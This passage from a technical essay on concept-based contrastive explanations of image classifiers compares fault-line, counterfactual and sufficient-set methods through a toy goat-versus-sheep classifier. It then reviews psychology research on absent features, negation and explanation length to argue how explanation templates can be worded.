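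The first step collects concepts from the classifier's last convolutional layer, which produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in the picture a pattern occurs. For each class, the program gives each map a weight equal to the average rate at which the class's logit changes with the map's values. It cuts out the picture regions that belong to the maps with the highest weights and clusters regions with similar activations. Each cluster becomes a concept. The second step uses concept vectors to select the concepts that influence each class, which gives one list for goats and another for sheep, neither of which includes concepts such as wheels.

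For their experiments, Akula and colleagues obtained 57 concepts for 80 ImageNet classes. They removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they couldn't find an automatic filter.

In the third step, the program decides which concepts to remove from the goat list and which to add from the sheep list. Each goat concept has a switch $\delta_{\text{pred}}$ that is either −1 (remove) or 0, and each sheep concept has a switch $\delta_{\text{alt}}$ that is either 1 (add) or 0. If $a'$ is the edited list of activations, the program minimises

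$$\alpha D + \beta \lVert\delta_{\text{pred}}\rVert_1 + \lambda \lVert\delta_{\text{alt}}\rVert_1, \qquad D = \max\{ z_{\text{pred}}(a') - z_{\text{alt}}(a'),\ -\tau \}.$$

$D$ is the margin after the edit, except that it can't fall below $-\tau$. Minimising $D$ lowers the margin until the sheep logit is ahead by $\tau$.

The first version of the *CX-ToM* paper describes this backwards, stating that $D$ is lowest when the logit of the predicted class is greater than that of the alternative by at least $\tau$. A program that followed this description would look for changes that keep the image classified as a goat. The sentence closely resembles one that Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote about pertinent positives, where it is correct. In a later version, Akula and colleagues changed "greater" to "smaller", which agrees with the formula.

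Their formula for the edited activations also seems to contain a mistake. It multiplies the original activations, element by element, by two sums, one of the chosen goat vectors and one of the chosen sheep vectors. If every switch in either list is 0, that list's sum is zero, and so are the edited activations. This would happen if the program made no change, and also with any fault-line that only removes concepts, such as the bumps that separate a toad from a frog, or only adds them. Adding the vectors to the activations would fit the description better.

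Because each switch is either on or off, the two penalties count changes. In the small classifier, adding wool has a penalty of $\lambda$, and removing the horns and beard has a penalty of $2\beta$. If $\lambda$ is less than $2\beta$, the explanation is the missing wool. If it is greater, the explanation is the presence of the horns and beard. Whoever sets $\lambda$ and $\beta$ therefore influences which explanation readers get.

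The solution also depends on $\tau$. Both minimal change sets bring the margin to −0.5, so either is enough if $\tau$ is 0.5. If $\tau$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is large, the program makes all three changes, which bring the margin to −4. The result contains the same concepts as the original goat sentence, although adding wool alone would have changed the label.

Akula and colleagues solve the problem with FISTA, an algorithm that takes small steps through continuous values. The switches have only two settings and most of the networks are not linear, so FISTA is not guaranteed to find the smallest set. The constraints also don't check what is in the picture. The two lists describe classes, so the program could suggest removing horns from a goat that has none.

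### Allowing only changes that make sense

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) added this check. They wanted to explain a model's errors, so their alternative class is the correct one. For example, if a model labels a zebra "African hunting dog", the program searches for concepts to add or remove so that the label becomes "zebra". They trained detectors for 170 concepts, using 100 pictures with each concept and 100 without, and dropped two concepts whose detectors were less than 70% accurate.

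Let $a$ be the picture's activations, $h$ the rest of the network and $y$ the correct class. The program chooses a weight $w_i$ for every concept to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(y,\ h\big(a + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The vector $\tilde{c}_i$ is the ordinary concept vector multiplied by $d_i^{\max}$, the highest detector score among the training pictures, so all the weights have a comparable scale. The other two terms favour few and small changes.

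Each weight also has bounds, which depend on the detector's score $d_i$ for the picture:

$$\frac{d_i^{\min} - d_i}{d_i^{\max}} \le w_i \le 0 \ \text{ if the concept is present}, \qquad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{d_i^{\max} - d_i}{d_i^{\max}} \ \text{ if it is absent}.$$

The program can therefore only remove concepts that are present and only add concepts that are absent. Suppose the scores for stripes range from −2 to 3 in the training pictures. For a picture that scores 0.6, stripes count as present and their weight can be anything from −0.87 to 0. For a picture that scores −0.1, they count as absent and the weight can be anything from 0 to 1.03. After each step of the search, the program moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest allowed value. (The paper prints $d_i^{\min}$ as the denominator of the lower bound, but that would make the bound positive and is probably a slip.)

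The bounds depend on how accurate the detectors are. In one of Abid and colleagues' examples, the model labels a zebra as a dog because its stripes are faint. If the detector counts the faint stripes as present, the program can't add more, and the explanation can't include them. A higher threshold for counting a concept as present would avoid this. Abid and colleagues allow for one, but their default is zero.

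Their method also produces graded weights instead of a set of concepts. If the small classifier accepted fractions, adding 0.86 of a full amount of wool would bring the margin to zero. A yes-or-no sentence can't express that, so someone would have to round the weights and check that the rounded changes still change the label. Even before rounding, the search doesn't guarantee a new label, because it balances the probability of the correct class against the size of the change.

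Every method that edits activations along a detector's own direction has a more basic problem. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain that the best direction for detecting a concept usually differs from the direction in which the network's activations move when the concept is added.

Suppose there are only two activations, and that adding one unit of wool moves them by (1, 0) and adding one unit of grass moves them by (1, 1). A wool detector's score should not depend on grass, so the detector uses the direction (1, −1), which gives wool a score of 1 and grass a score of 0. But moving the activations by (1, −1) adds two units of wool and removes one unit of grass, so a program that "adds wool" this way may change the label by removing grass. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead estimate how the activations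 $a$ vary with the detector's score $s$, as $\operatorname{cov}(a, s)/\operatorname{var}(s)$. If wool and grass occur independently, this gives (1, 0), which is the change that adding wool causes.

### Taking the concepts from text

Collecting 200 pictures for each concept is slow, and the choice of pictures affects the result. In *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues avoid collecting pictures with CounTEX, which makes its concept directions from text. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers, to convert "a photo of object" and "a photo of stripe object" into two lists. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction for stripes. The wording depends on the type of concept, so for a scene such as snow, the second phrase is "a photo of object on snow".

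These directions apply to CLIP's numbers, not to the classifier's activations, so CounTEX trains two small networks to translate between them. The first, $P$, turns the classifier's activations into CLIP's numbers, and the second, $Q$, turns them back. Training rewards each for accurate translation, and both for returning the original activations after a round trip. It needs pictures but no labels. The program then edits the picture in CLIP's space and sends the result through the rest of the classifier:

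$$h\Big(Q\big(P(a) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i v_i\big)\Big)$$

The search resembles that of Abid and colleagues but adds a penalty for moving far from the original picture. The user can name any target class, and the search stops as soon as the classifier predicts it.

To turn a polar bear into a grizzly bear, the main changes the program proposed were adding "brown", "campsite" and "monastery", and removing "white", "snow" and "iceberg". The colours would make a good explanation, and the campsite and the snow may show that the classifier relies on the background, but "monastery" is harder to justify. A large vocabulary takes almost no effort to create when the concepts are words, but it gives the search more irrelevant concepts to choose from.

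CounTEX's objective also doesn't limit concept changes based on which concepts are present. One of its strongest recommendations for turning a blue jay into a mallard was to remove a "long-legged-like" shape, which a blue jay doesn't have.

Bounds don't always prevent this either. Kim and colleagues used both methods to explain why a picture showed a Granny Smith apple and not a strawberry. Abid and colleagues' method gave "grass" a large negative weight although the picture contained no grass, while CounTEX gave the most weight to "green". Pictures of grass are nearly always green, so the grass detector had probably learned to respond to the colour. If so, it would have detected grass in the picture, and the bounds would have allowed the program to remove it.

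### Sufficient sets and how they relate to change sets

A gradient search returns one answer even when several exist. Canizales and colleagues instead define exactly what counts as an answer and try to list every one.

Let $b$ be a list with one entry per concept, 1 if the program keeps the concept as it is and 0 if it erases it. Let $F(b)$ be the label the classifier gives after those erasures, and $k$ the original label. A set of concepts $X$ is sufficient if

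$$F(b) = k \ \text{ for every } b \text{ that keeps all the concepts in } X,$$

and no smaller part of $X$ has this property. It is a minimal change set if

$$F(b) \neq k \ \text{ for some } b \text{ that keeps all the concepts outside } X,$$

and again no smaller part of $X$ will do.

The same definitions work if the program can switch concepts on as well as off, which the goat picture requires. A sufficient set can then include the absence of wool. If wool stays absent, keeping the horns guarantees a margin of at least 1 with or without the beard, and keeping the beard guarantees at least 1.5 with or without the horns. The absence of wool isn't enough alone, because removing both the horns and the beard gives a margin of −0.5. Keeping the horns and beard isn't enough either, because adding wool could change the class. The sufficient sets are therefore {no wool, horns} and {no wool, beard}.

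Every sufficient set shares at least one concept with every minimal change set:

| | {add wool} | {remove horns, remove beard} |
|---|---|---|
| {no wool, horns} | wool | horns |
| {no wool, beard} | wool | beard |

Every sufficient set must share at least one concept with every change set. If two such sets had no concept in common, the program could switch every concept in the change set without altering the sufficient set. The label would then have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible.

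A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one concept with every set in the family. The sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and vice versa. Anyone who has all the sets of one kind can therefore work out the other kind without running the classifier again.

### How a concept is erased

Canizales and colleagues also take their concept vectors from CLIP's text lists. Related concepts have overlapping vectors, so subtracting the part of the picture's list that lies along "horns" would also change its score for "beard". Their own erasure method finds the list closest to the original in which the erased concepts score zero and all the others keep their scores. If $z$ is the original list, $C$ the matrix of concept vectors and $t$ the list of desired scores, the result is

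$$r = z - C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}\,(C^{\top}z - t),$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which stands in for an ordinary inverse when some concept vectors are combinations of others. If the vectors don't overlap at all, this reduces to the simple subtraction.

The program then maps the edited list back to the classifier, and much of the erased concept can survive this step. In one check, a separate detector that read the classifier's activations gave pictures with wheels a score of 0.92. The score fell to 0.79 after the program erased wheels, but it also fell to 0.84 after it erased ears. An unchanged label after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the classifier didn't need the concept.

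Canizales and colleagues compare their method with two existing ones. One of these, SPLiCE, rebuilds the picture's list from a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones. With one type of network, SPLiCE often changed the label before it had erased anything, so they didn't use it there.

### Reducing each check to one run

With 300 concepts, checking whether a set of two is sufficient would mean trying every combination of the other 298. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that once the classifier gives the original label, restoring an erased concept never changes it. The program can then check whether a set is sufficient by erasing every other concept, which is the worst case, and running the network once. To check a change set, the program erases only that set and runs the network once.

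The assumption fails whenever a concept in the picture counts against its label. For example, the small classifier gives a horned, woolly sheep a margin of −2.5. Erasing everything gives −0.5, which is still "sheep", so even the empty set passes the single check for sufficiency. But if the program erases everything except the horns, the margin is 1 and the label is "goat". The true sufficient set is {wool}.

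Canizales and colleagues tested how often this matters. They took the 50 sufficient sets that applied to the most pictures, restored ten randomly chosen concepts one at a time, and checked the label after each. In the eight groups of pictures with enough examples, the label stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the group. They consider this adequate support for the assumption. It seems adequate for the best groups but not for the worst, satellite pictures of rivers that the model had mistaken for cropland, where the label changed in almost half the checks.

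The single check is safer for change sets, because Canizales and colleagues prove that it picks out the same minimal sets as the full definition even without monotonicity. If a smaller group of erasures changes the label, that group is itself a change set, so the larger one is not minimal. However, the proof doesn't rule out a failure in their main algorithm, which starts with a large set and deletes one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, the algorithm can reach a set where deleting any single concept leaves a set that doesn't change the label, even though a much smaller subset would.

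### Listing the sets

The main algorithm, adapted from earlier work on formal explanations, uses hitting sets to choose what to test next. It picks a smallest set that contains at least one concept from every change set found so far, holds those concepts fixed and changes all the others. If the label stays the same, the set is sufficient, and the algorithm removes any concepts not needed to keep the label. If the label changes, the concepts outside the set form a change set, and the algorithm shrinks that instead. It never picks a set that contains a sufficient set it has already found.

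For the goat picture, with switching allowed in both directions, four proposals are enough:

| Held fixed | Margin after switching the rest | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | {add wool} is a change set |
| No wool | −0.5 | {remove horns, remove beard} is a change set |
| No wool, horns | 1 | This set is sufficient |
| No wool, beard | 1.5 | This set is sufficient |

After the first proposal, the program has a change set that contains all four concepts. It can drop the horns, the beard and the grass from this set and still get "sheep", so only wool remains. Every later proposal has to include wool. After the fourth proposal, any set that shares a concept with each of the two change sets would contain one of the two sufficient sets, so the list is complete.

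In practice, the search seldom finishes. Canizales and colleagues used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and stopped this algorithm after 250 proposals per picture. They then ran a follow-up search to test whether change sets found for one picture also worked for others in the same group. For correctly labelled cars, this brought the average to about 1,600 change sets per picture. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to more pictures than larger sets, which is a reason to report the smaller sets first.

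### What happens to wool if concepts can only be erased

If concepts can only be erased, {add wool} is ruled out and {remove horns, remove beard} is the only change set left. The sufficient sets become {horns} and {beard}, since either one keeps the margin above zero when wool can't be added. An explanation based on these sets can't include wool, which the goat lacks, even though wool has the largest weight in the classifier. A search for pertinent negatives has the opposite limitation, because it can add wool but can't remove the horns and beard.

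The method of Canizales and colleagues can represent absences in a different form, as negative scores. They subtract the average from every picture's list before scoring the concepts, so a score of zero means an average amount and a negative score means less than average. Erasing a concept with a negative score therefore increases the amount of that concept. One of their change sets for a picture of a ship consists of "bay" with a positive sign and "countryside" with a negative one.

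Suppose half the pictures used for the average show each concept, so that erasing a concept in the small classifier sets its value to 0.5. Erasing the horns lowers the goat's margin by 0.75, erasing the beard lowers it by 1, and erasing the absence of wool lowers it by 1.75. No two of these reductions add up to the margin of 3, but all three together bring it to −0.5. Surprisingly, the only minimal change set now contains the horns, the beard and the missing wool, exactly the concepts in the original goat sentence. But it supports only the weaker claim that the label would change if the animal were average in all three respects. To find out whether adding wool would be enough, we have to define a full amount for the program to add, as Abid and colleagues do with their scaled vectors.

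### Changing to a named class

The formal definition of a change set accepts any new label, which can hide the answer to the reader's question. Suppose the small classifier has a third class, antelope, whose logit is

$$z_{\text{antelope}} = 2.5 \times \text{horns} - \text{beard} - 2 \times \text{wool} + 0.5 \times \text{grass}.$$

For the original picture, the logits are 4 for goat, 2 for antelope and 1 for sheep. Without the beard, they are 2.5, 3 and 1.5, so the label becomes "antelope". Under the formal definition, {remove beard} is now a change set, and {remove horns, remove beard} no longer counts because it isn't minimal. The explanation "because it has a beard" answers "why goat rather than antelope?" but not "why goat rather than sheep?", because the goat logit is still 1 higher than the sheep logit without the beard.

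Replacing the test "is the label different?" with "is the margin between goat and sheep negative?" restores the original two change sets. The argument about hitting sets still holds, because it works for any yes-or-no test that the original picture passes. The sufficient sets now keep goat ahead of sheep, regardless of the other classes' logits. The new test needs no extra forward passes, since each one already produces both logits.

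A negative margin doesn't guarantee that the new label is "sheep", because a third class could have a higher logit than either. The loss for fault-lines has the same problem, since it compares only two logits, although fault-lines are defined as changing the label to the alternative class. A user who needs the label to become "sheep" can test whether sheep has the highest logit. For the question "why goat rather than sheep?", the sign of the margin is the better test, because a higher logit for antelope doesn't affect how goat and sheep compare.

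Using the margin can also remove the need for monotonicity. If only a linear step follows the activations and each erasure changes the margin by a fixed amount, the program can find the worst case directly by erasing the concepts that favour the predicted class and keeping those that favour the alternative. For the horned sheep, it erases the wool and keeps the horns. The margin is then 1 in favour of goat, so a single run shows that the empty set is not sufficient.

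## Wording the explanation: presence, absence and length

A search for minimal change sets produces a list such as {add wool} and {remove horns, remove beard}. Most programs turn this list into an explanation using a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the classes and concepts. Whoever writes the template decides whether to mention absences, whether to give degrees, how many concepts to include and how to join them.

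Even the word "and" can mislead. The small made-up classifier favours goat over sheep whenever the animal has no wool and has either horns or a beard. The original goat sentence, "it has horns and a beard and has no wool", is true of the picture, but a reader who takes it as the classifier's rule will wrongly expect a goat with horns but no beard to be classified as a sheep. A correct version, though longer and rather clumsy, is "it has no wool, and it has horns and a beard, either of which would have been enough".

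The table compares three wordings of the same result and shows what a reader who takes each one literally could work out about two altered pictures. Adding wool changes the classifier's answer to sheep, and removing the beard leaves it as goat.

| Wording of "goat rather than sheep" | The goat with wool added (sheep) | The goat without its beard (goat) |
|---|---|---|
| "It has horns and a beard." | Probably expects goat, which is wrong | Can't tell whether horns are enough |
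| "It has horns and a beard and has no wool." | Expects sheep, which is right | May expect sheep, which is wrong |
| "It is more horned and bearded, and less woolly, than a typical sheep." | Knows that wool favours sheep, but not whether it is enough | Knows that the change favours sheep, but not whether it is enough |

Listing only the concepts that are present leaves out the most here, because wool, which is absent, has the largest weight in the classifier. That is a good reason to mention its absence, if readers can use that information.

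### Absences are harder to learn from

In 1969, Jenkins and Sainsbury found that pigeons learn faster when the presence of a feature signals a reward than when its absence does. Later studies found this feature-positive effect in monkeys and honeybees. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes the experiment by Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) that firmly established the effect in humans. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned whether they were right. For some participants a card was good if it had a triangle, and for others if it had no triangle. Participants needed 17.8 trials on average to discover the rule about presence and 62.9 for the rule about absence.

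Other studies found smaller differences. When Richardson and Massel (1982) gave both tasks to the same people, the averages were 39 and 59 trials. Rassin gave 82 students ten pages showing groups of symbols, some with a picture of a cat in the centre, and asked what predicted the cat. On average, the students solved 2.93 of the five pages where the answer was a symbol's presence and 2.52 of the five where it was an absence. Only 40% did better with presences, while 20% did better with absences. The difference may have been so small partly because Rassin's students could see all the examples for a problem at once, so they didn't have to remember which symbols had appeared earlier.

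Participants in all these studies had to discover for themselves that an absence mattered. A contrastive explanation tells readers this by naming the wool, so the 17.8 and 62.9 trials probably overstate the difficulty for them.

*Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues, 2013) reports a closer test, in which participants saw exactly what was present and what was absent. The 126 participants read about two decks of 100 cards and saw a table of how many cards in each deck carried each of four or five letters. They then saw one card, with a list of the letters on it and the letters missing from it, and judged which deck it had probably come from or answered that both were equally likely. The letters on the card always pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other.

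In the first of three studies, participants got 1.31 out of every 2 problems right when the present letters pointed to the correct deck, and 0.65 out of 2 when the missing letters did. Guessing among the three answers would give about 0.67. Cherubini and colleagues suspected that people struggled with missing letters because the table showed only how often each letter was present, so they gave a second group the frequencies of both presence and absence, and a third group only the frequencies of absence. The results were similar. The second group scored 1.36 with present letters and 0.48 with missing ones, and the third scored 1.20 and 0.51.

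The card problem has the same structure as a choice between goat and sheep. In the earlier weight-of-evidence example, the missing wool counted for more than the horns. These experiments suggest that a reader told about both will still rely more on the horns. A template could counter this by putting the strongest reason first and calling it the strongest, though none of these studies tested that.

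Cherubini and colleagues also mention a 1981 study with a different result, in which Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead examined physicians' diagnoses in a real clinic and found no significant tendency to undervalue absent symptoms. They treated this cautiously, because a missing symptom often accompanies a present one, and the physicians may have relied on the present one. But it is also plausible that experts have learned which absences matter, as a birdwatcher would have in order to tell similar species apart.

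A warning may also help. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), telling participants that the answer might lie in something missing reduced the effect. An explanation program could include a line such as "missing features can matter as much as visible ones".

### When readers expect the missing feature

Absences also take longer to read about. In an experiment by Clark and Chase (1972), people saw a star and a plus sign, one above the other, and judged whether a sentence about them was true. According to a summary by Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for such experiments, people judged "star is above plus" faster than "star is not above plus". They were also slower with "below" than with "above", so some words can slow people down even without "not".

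People tend to be slowest at checking a sentence against a picture when the sentence is negative and true. This may be because they first check the positive version, such as "the star is above the plus", find that it doesn't match the picture, and then reverse their answer. An explanation that cites an absent concept, such as "It has no wool", is a true negative sentence whenever the detector is right, so it uses the kind of sentence that people find hardest.

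How much longer a negative sentence takes to process depends heavily on what the reader expects, however. In *A pragmatic account of the processing of negative sentences*, Nordmeyer and Frank (2014) showed people a character who was holding either objects, such as two apples, or nothing. The participants judged whether sentences such as "Bob has no apples" were true. Some first saw three other boys, all holding apples, and the rest saw a blank screen. After the blank screen, participants were slow to judge true negative sentences. In the statistical model of reaction times, a negative added about 260 milliseconds more to true sentences than to false ones, and seeing the other boys removed about 227 of those milliseconds.

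In a second experiment, Nordmeyer and Frank varied how many of the other boys had apples. People generally answered faster as the number rose, especially for true negative sentences, though they slowed down slightly when every boy had them. The explanation they propose is that listeners expect speakers to choose informative words. In their model, the probability that a speaker uses the words $w$ is

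$$P(w) \propto \frac{1}{|w|}\, e^{-D(w)},$$

where $|w|$ is the number of people the words could describe and $D(w)$ is a cost that grows with the number of words. The less probable the words, the longer the predicted reaction time. Suppose Bob is one of five boys. If the other four have no apples, "no apples" describes all five, and the fraction is 1/5. If three of the four have apples, it describes only Bob and one other boy, and the fraction is 1/2. The model's predictions correlated at 0.76 with the measured times, but it didn't predict the slight slowing when everyone else had apples.

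Two other studies fit this account. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read sentences such as "in moderation, drinking red wine isn't bad" and "a baby bunny's fur isn't very hard". The words "in moderation" make the first sentence natural to say, while the second is unnatural because nobody needs to be told that a bunny's fur isn't hard. In the natural sentences, words that made the sentence false produced a larger response than words that made it true, as happens in positive sentences. In the unnatural ones, the responses were similar. People can therefore understand a negative immediately when there is a reason to use it.

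Wason (1965), in *The contexts of plausible denial*, used sets of eight items, seven of which were alike. Some participants described each set as an exception and the rest, and others described it as a smaller and a larger class. The items were the same, but only the first description made it easier to respond to statements denying that the odd item had the property of the others.

In a contrastive explanation, the words "rather than a sheep" can set up an expectation, as the boys with apples do. The phrase brings sheep to mind, and most readers know that sheep have wool, so "it has no wool" responds to something they already expect. Lipton's difference condition and its amendments select the same absences on logical grounds.

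Explaining a classification by an absent feature works only if the reader knows the alternative class. The explanation that a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it lacks black wings will seem odd to someone who has never seen a tanager. For that reader, the template should also state the expected feature, as in "scarlet tanagers have black wings, and this bird doesn't". Wason's results also suggest presenting the animal as an exception, as in "most sheep have wool, but this animal has none".

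What the picture shows in place of the missing feature also matters. In *The pragmatics of negation across contexts*, people rated negative sentences as more natural when the thing was simply missing than when something else had taken its place. The cardinal has red wings instead of black ones, so the affirmative "its wings are red, whereas a scarlet tanager's are black" is probably better than "it has no black wings".

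A template can avoid other negatives in the same way only when the missing feature has a clear opposite. "Smooth skin" can replace "no bumps" in the comparison between a frog and a toad, but "not red" has no such replacement because the object could be any other colour. Replacing the negative also changes the claim slightly. Testing a detector for bumps doesn't test one for smoothness, and skin hidden under mud may show neither.

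### Yes-or-no features and graded ones

The best-known experiments on yes-or-no features in explanations used tabular data rather than images. Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023), in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*, tested how well people understood a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. The app used categorical features, such as a full or empty stomach, and continuous ones, such as body weight. In the first study, with 127 participants, people predicted the app's decisions more accurately for the categorical features. In the second study, with 211 participants, people also did better when the researchers had converted continuous features into categories.

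The second study is more relevant to images, because a binary concept is also a continuous score that someone has divided into categories. But its participants could take the facts for granted, such as whether the driver had eaten, whereas readers of a concept explanation often misjudge what a picture contains, and so do detectors. The study therefore supports the idea that people can reason more easily with categories once they have them. It doesn't show that a photograph is easier to understand when a program has reduced it to categories.

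The same study compared causal explanations, which give the reason for a decision, with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed it. For the goat, a causal explanation might be "goat, because it has no wool", and a counterfactual one might be "if it had wool, the label would have been sheep". People who read either kind predicted the app's decisions better than people with no explanation, but those who read counterfactual explanations did no better than those who read causal ones. The counterfactual readers were more satisfied with their explanations, though, and trusted them more. A designer who chooses the wording people prefer could therefore pick one that is no more helpful to them.

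Research on how people learn categories offers another argument for yes-or-no features. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Jacob Feldman (2000) tested people on a wide range of categories defined by three or four such features. A category's Boolean complexity is the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it, counted as the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Feldman found that the difficulty of learning a category rose in proportion to its Boolean complexity.

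By this measure, "horns and no wool" has a complexity of 2. The small classifier's exact rule for preferring goat to sheep, "no wool, and horns or a beard", has a complexity of 3. "Either horns or wool, but not both" has a complexity of 4, although it involves only two features, because each must appear twice in the formula, as in "horns and no wool, or wool and no horns". A sentence with few concepts can therefore still be hard to follow if the concepts interact.

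Feldman's result doesn't apply directly to explanations of images, because his participants learned the categories from examples and could clearly see each feature. The measure also gives "wool" and "no wool" the same length, even though people in Newman and colleagues' experiment took more than three times as long to discover an absence.

The main difficulty is that a large network can rarely be described by a short rule. If dozens of concepts each add a little to the margin, a formula listing every combination that favours goat could be enormous. The goat sentence is short because it describes one picture and leaves out most of the network. Given Feldman's finding, people will probably remember the sentence easily, but they may also remember it as a rule for all goats.

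A yes-or-no wording also discards information that can change the label. Suppose the small classifier uses amounts of each concept from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 and 1. For an animal with no beard and no wool, the margin is

$$M = -0.5 + 1.5 \times \text{horns},$$

so the classifier favours goat only if the amount of horns is more than a third. If the detector counts horns as present from 0.25 upwards, "it has horns and has no wool" describes an animal with an amount of 0.9 and another with 0.3. The margins are 0.85 and −0.05, so the first is a goat and the second a sheep, with the same description.

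"More horn-like" would separate these two animals, but readers may think it describes the size of the horns, when a higher score may only mean that the picture shows them more clearly. Readers also need to know what the animal is being compared with. "More horned than a typical sheep" describes almost any goat, and "more horned than this sheep" depends on which sheep the program chose. Graded wording also gives no cut-off, so readers can't tell how much less horned the goat would have to be for the label to change.

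Yes-or-no wording seems better when every concept in the explanation is far from its cut-off. When a concept is close to its cut-off, the sentence should indicate this.

### How many reasons to give

Miller's survey found that people usually expect one or two causes, and based on this, the textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends giving one to three. The chapter also acknowledges that people often care more about whether an explanation is selective than about whether it is true, so a reader's preference for a short explanation is weak evidence that it describes the model well.

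Some evidence also favours longer explanations. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied the completeness of a music recommender's explanations (how much of the system they covered) and their soundness (how accurately they described the parts they covered). More complete explanations helped people understand the system, and people found them more worth the effort of reading. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

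These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Miller's review describes what people expect when they ask about a single event, while users of a recommender want to know how it behaves in general so that they can correct it. Someone who asks about one strange label on one photograph is closer to Miller's case. A single short contrast will probably not be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier for the next thousand photographs, since that person, like the recommender's users, needs to know how the system behaves in general.

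*Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) presents DCNE, a method meant to shorten an explanation without losing much of what it covers. DCNE starts with an earlier technique that makes a separate heatmap for each neuron, which gives about 8,000 heatmaps for one picture and a medium-sized network. It keeps the heatmaps with the largest totals and uses matrix factorisation to combine them into ten that show different parts of the picture. It can then cluster similar heatmaps from many pictures of a class, which gave at most seven clusters per class in the experiments.

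To test the results, Kondapaneni and colleagues took 300 photographs of five bird species and outlined the two to four features that an ornithological guide uses to identify each species. The score for each feature was its overlap with the best-matching heatmap. A method can usually raise this score by producing more heatmaps, but DCNE produced a thirtieth as many as the earlier technique and scored only slightly lower.

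This shows that a short explanation can cover most of what an expert would point to, but not that ten heatmaps suit a reader. Kondapaneni and colleagues justify the number by citing George Miller's 1956 paper on the limit of about seven items, but that paper is about memory and simple judgements, not about understanding explanations. The bird guide needed at most four features per species. The method groups what influenced the network in each picture without subtracting one class from another, so some of its ten heatmaps may show features that both species share.

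When several concepts have the same effect, *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends choosing the most unusual one. It gives the example of a student who hasn't studied and fails a course after the teacher asks extra questions. If the teacher asks them 95 times out of 100, the natural explanation is that the student didn't study, but if the teacher asks them only twice in 100 times, it is that the teacher happened to ask. For the goat, this would favour a rare twisted horn over an ordinary beard if both moved the margin by the same amount.

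Another solution is to give few reasons but state how much of the difference they account for. An explanation comparing the small classifier's goat with a typical sheep could read "mainly because it has no wool, which accounts for half of the difference". This mentions one concept and makes it obvious that there are others. The beard and the horns can go in a second line or behind a link for readers who want them.

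### Names, example patches and borderline concepts

A template needs a name for every concept, but concepts that a program has found in the activations don't have names. If a person or a language model supplies one, readers will treat it as exact. That would be a mistake with Sharma's "rear landing gear" feature, because its strongest examples all came from one type of aircraft.

The simplest safeguard is to show a few example patches next to the name. A reader who sees five landing gears from the same type of aircraft might notice the problem. The examples should include some where the concept is only moderately active, since the strongest examples can be unusual. If people can't agree on a name, the program can use a neutral label such as "pattern 7" and rely on the patches. This avoids a misleading name, but the reader then has to work out what the patches have in common, a difficulty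 that readers of heatmaps also face.

Patches are particularly useful for absences, which a heatmap can't show. The program can take a patch of wool from a sheep picture and caption it "not found here". The patch also shows readers what they would expect to see in the alternative class, which makes the negative easier to understand even if they don't know what that class looks like. They still have to check the whole picture to confirm that a feature is missing, whereas one look at the right place is enough to confirm that it is present.

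For a concept that scores close to its cut-off, the template can have a third option besides "has" and "has no". "It has small horns" could be wrong, because a low score can also come from large horns that are blurred or half hidden. "The model may have detected horns" avoids this problem by making a claim only about the model. If the borderline concept decides the label, the explanation could add "without them, the label would have been sheep" to show how fragile the result is. If the label would be the same without the concept, leaving it out does little harm.

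### Two misreadings

The program bases the statement "It has no wool" only on a detector's score falling below a cut-off, though the wording seems to describe the animal itself. The animal may really have no wool, the wool may be outside the picture, or the detector may have missed it. Readers are most likely to be misled when the classifier has mistaken a sheep for a goat. Suppose that 90% of sheep pictures show wool and the detector is right 90% of the time, with or without wool. Out of 100 sheep pictures, it misses the wool in 9 and correctly reports its absence in another 9, so half of its "no wool" reports about sheep are false.

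"The model did not detect wool" is more accurate than "it has no wool" and only slightly longer. If the reader can see wool in the photograph, the shorter wording is wrong, but the longer one may point to the reason for the classifier's mistake. It may not be the reason, because the classifier could have registered the wool in a way that the detector can't read.

Readers may also mistake the difference between the two classes for the whole reason for the classification. Missing wool helps to explain why the classifier preferred goat to sheep, but many things other than goats also lack wool. The classifier also needed evidence of a four-legged animal, which the contrast omits because goats and sheep are both four-legged. Someone who learns only that "it is a goat because it has no wool" could expect the classifier to label a shorn sheep "goat", or to label any animal without wool "goat". The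 first expectation might be right, but the second is almost certainly wrong.

Naming both classes makes this mistake less likely, as does adding "mainly" when other concepts contributed. For the goat, a template that guards against both misreadings could produce: "Between goat and sheep, the model favoured goat, mainly because it did not detect the wool that most sheep have. It also detected horns and a beard, and either would have been enough without wool." This is about three times as long as the original sentence.

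## Checking the explanation against the model

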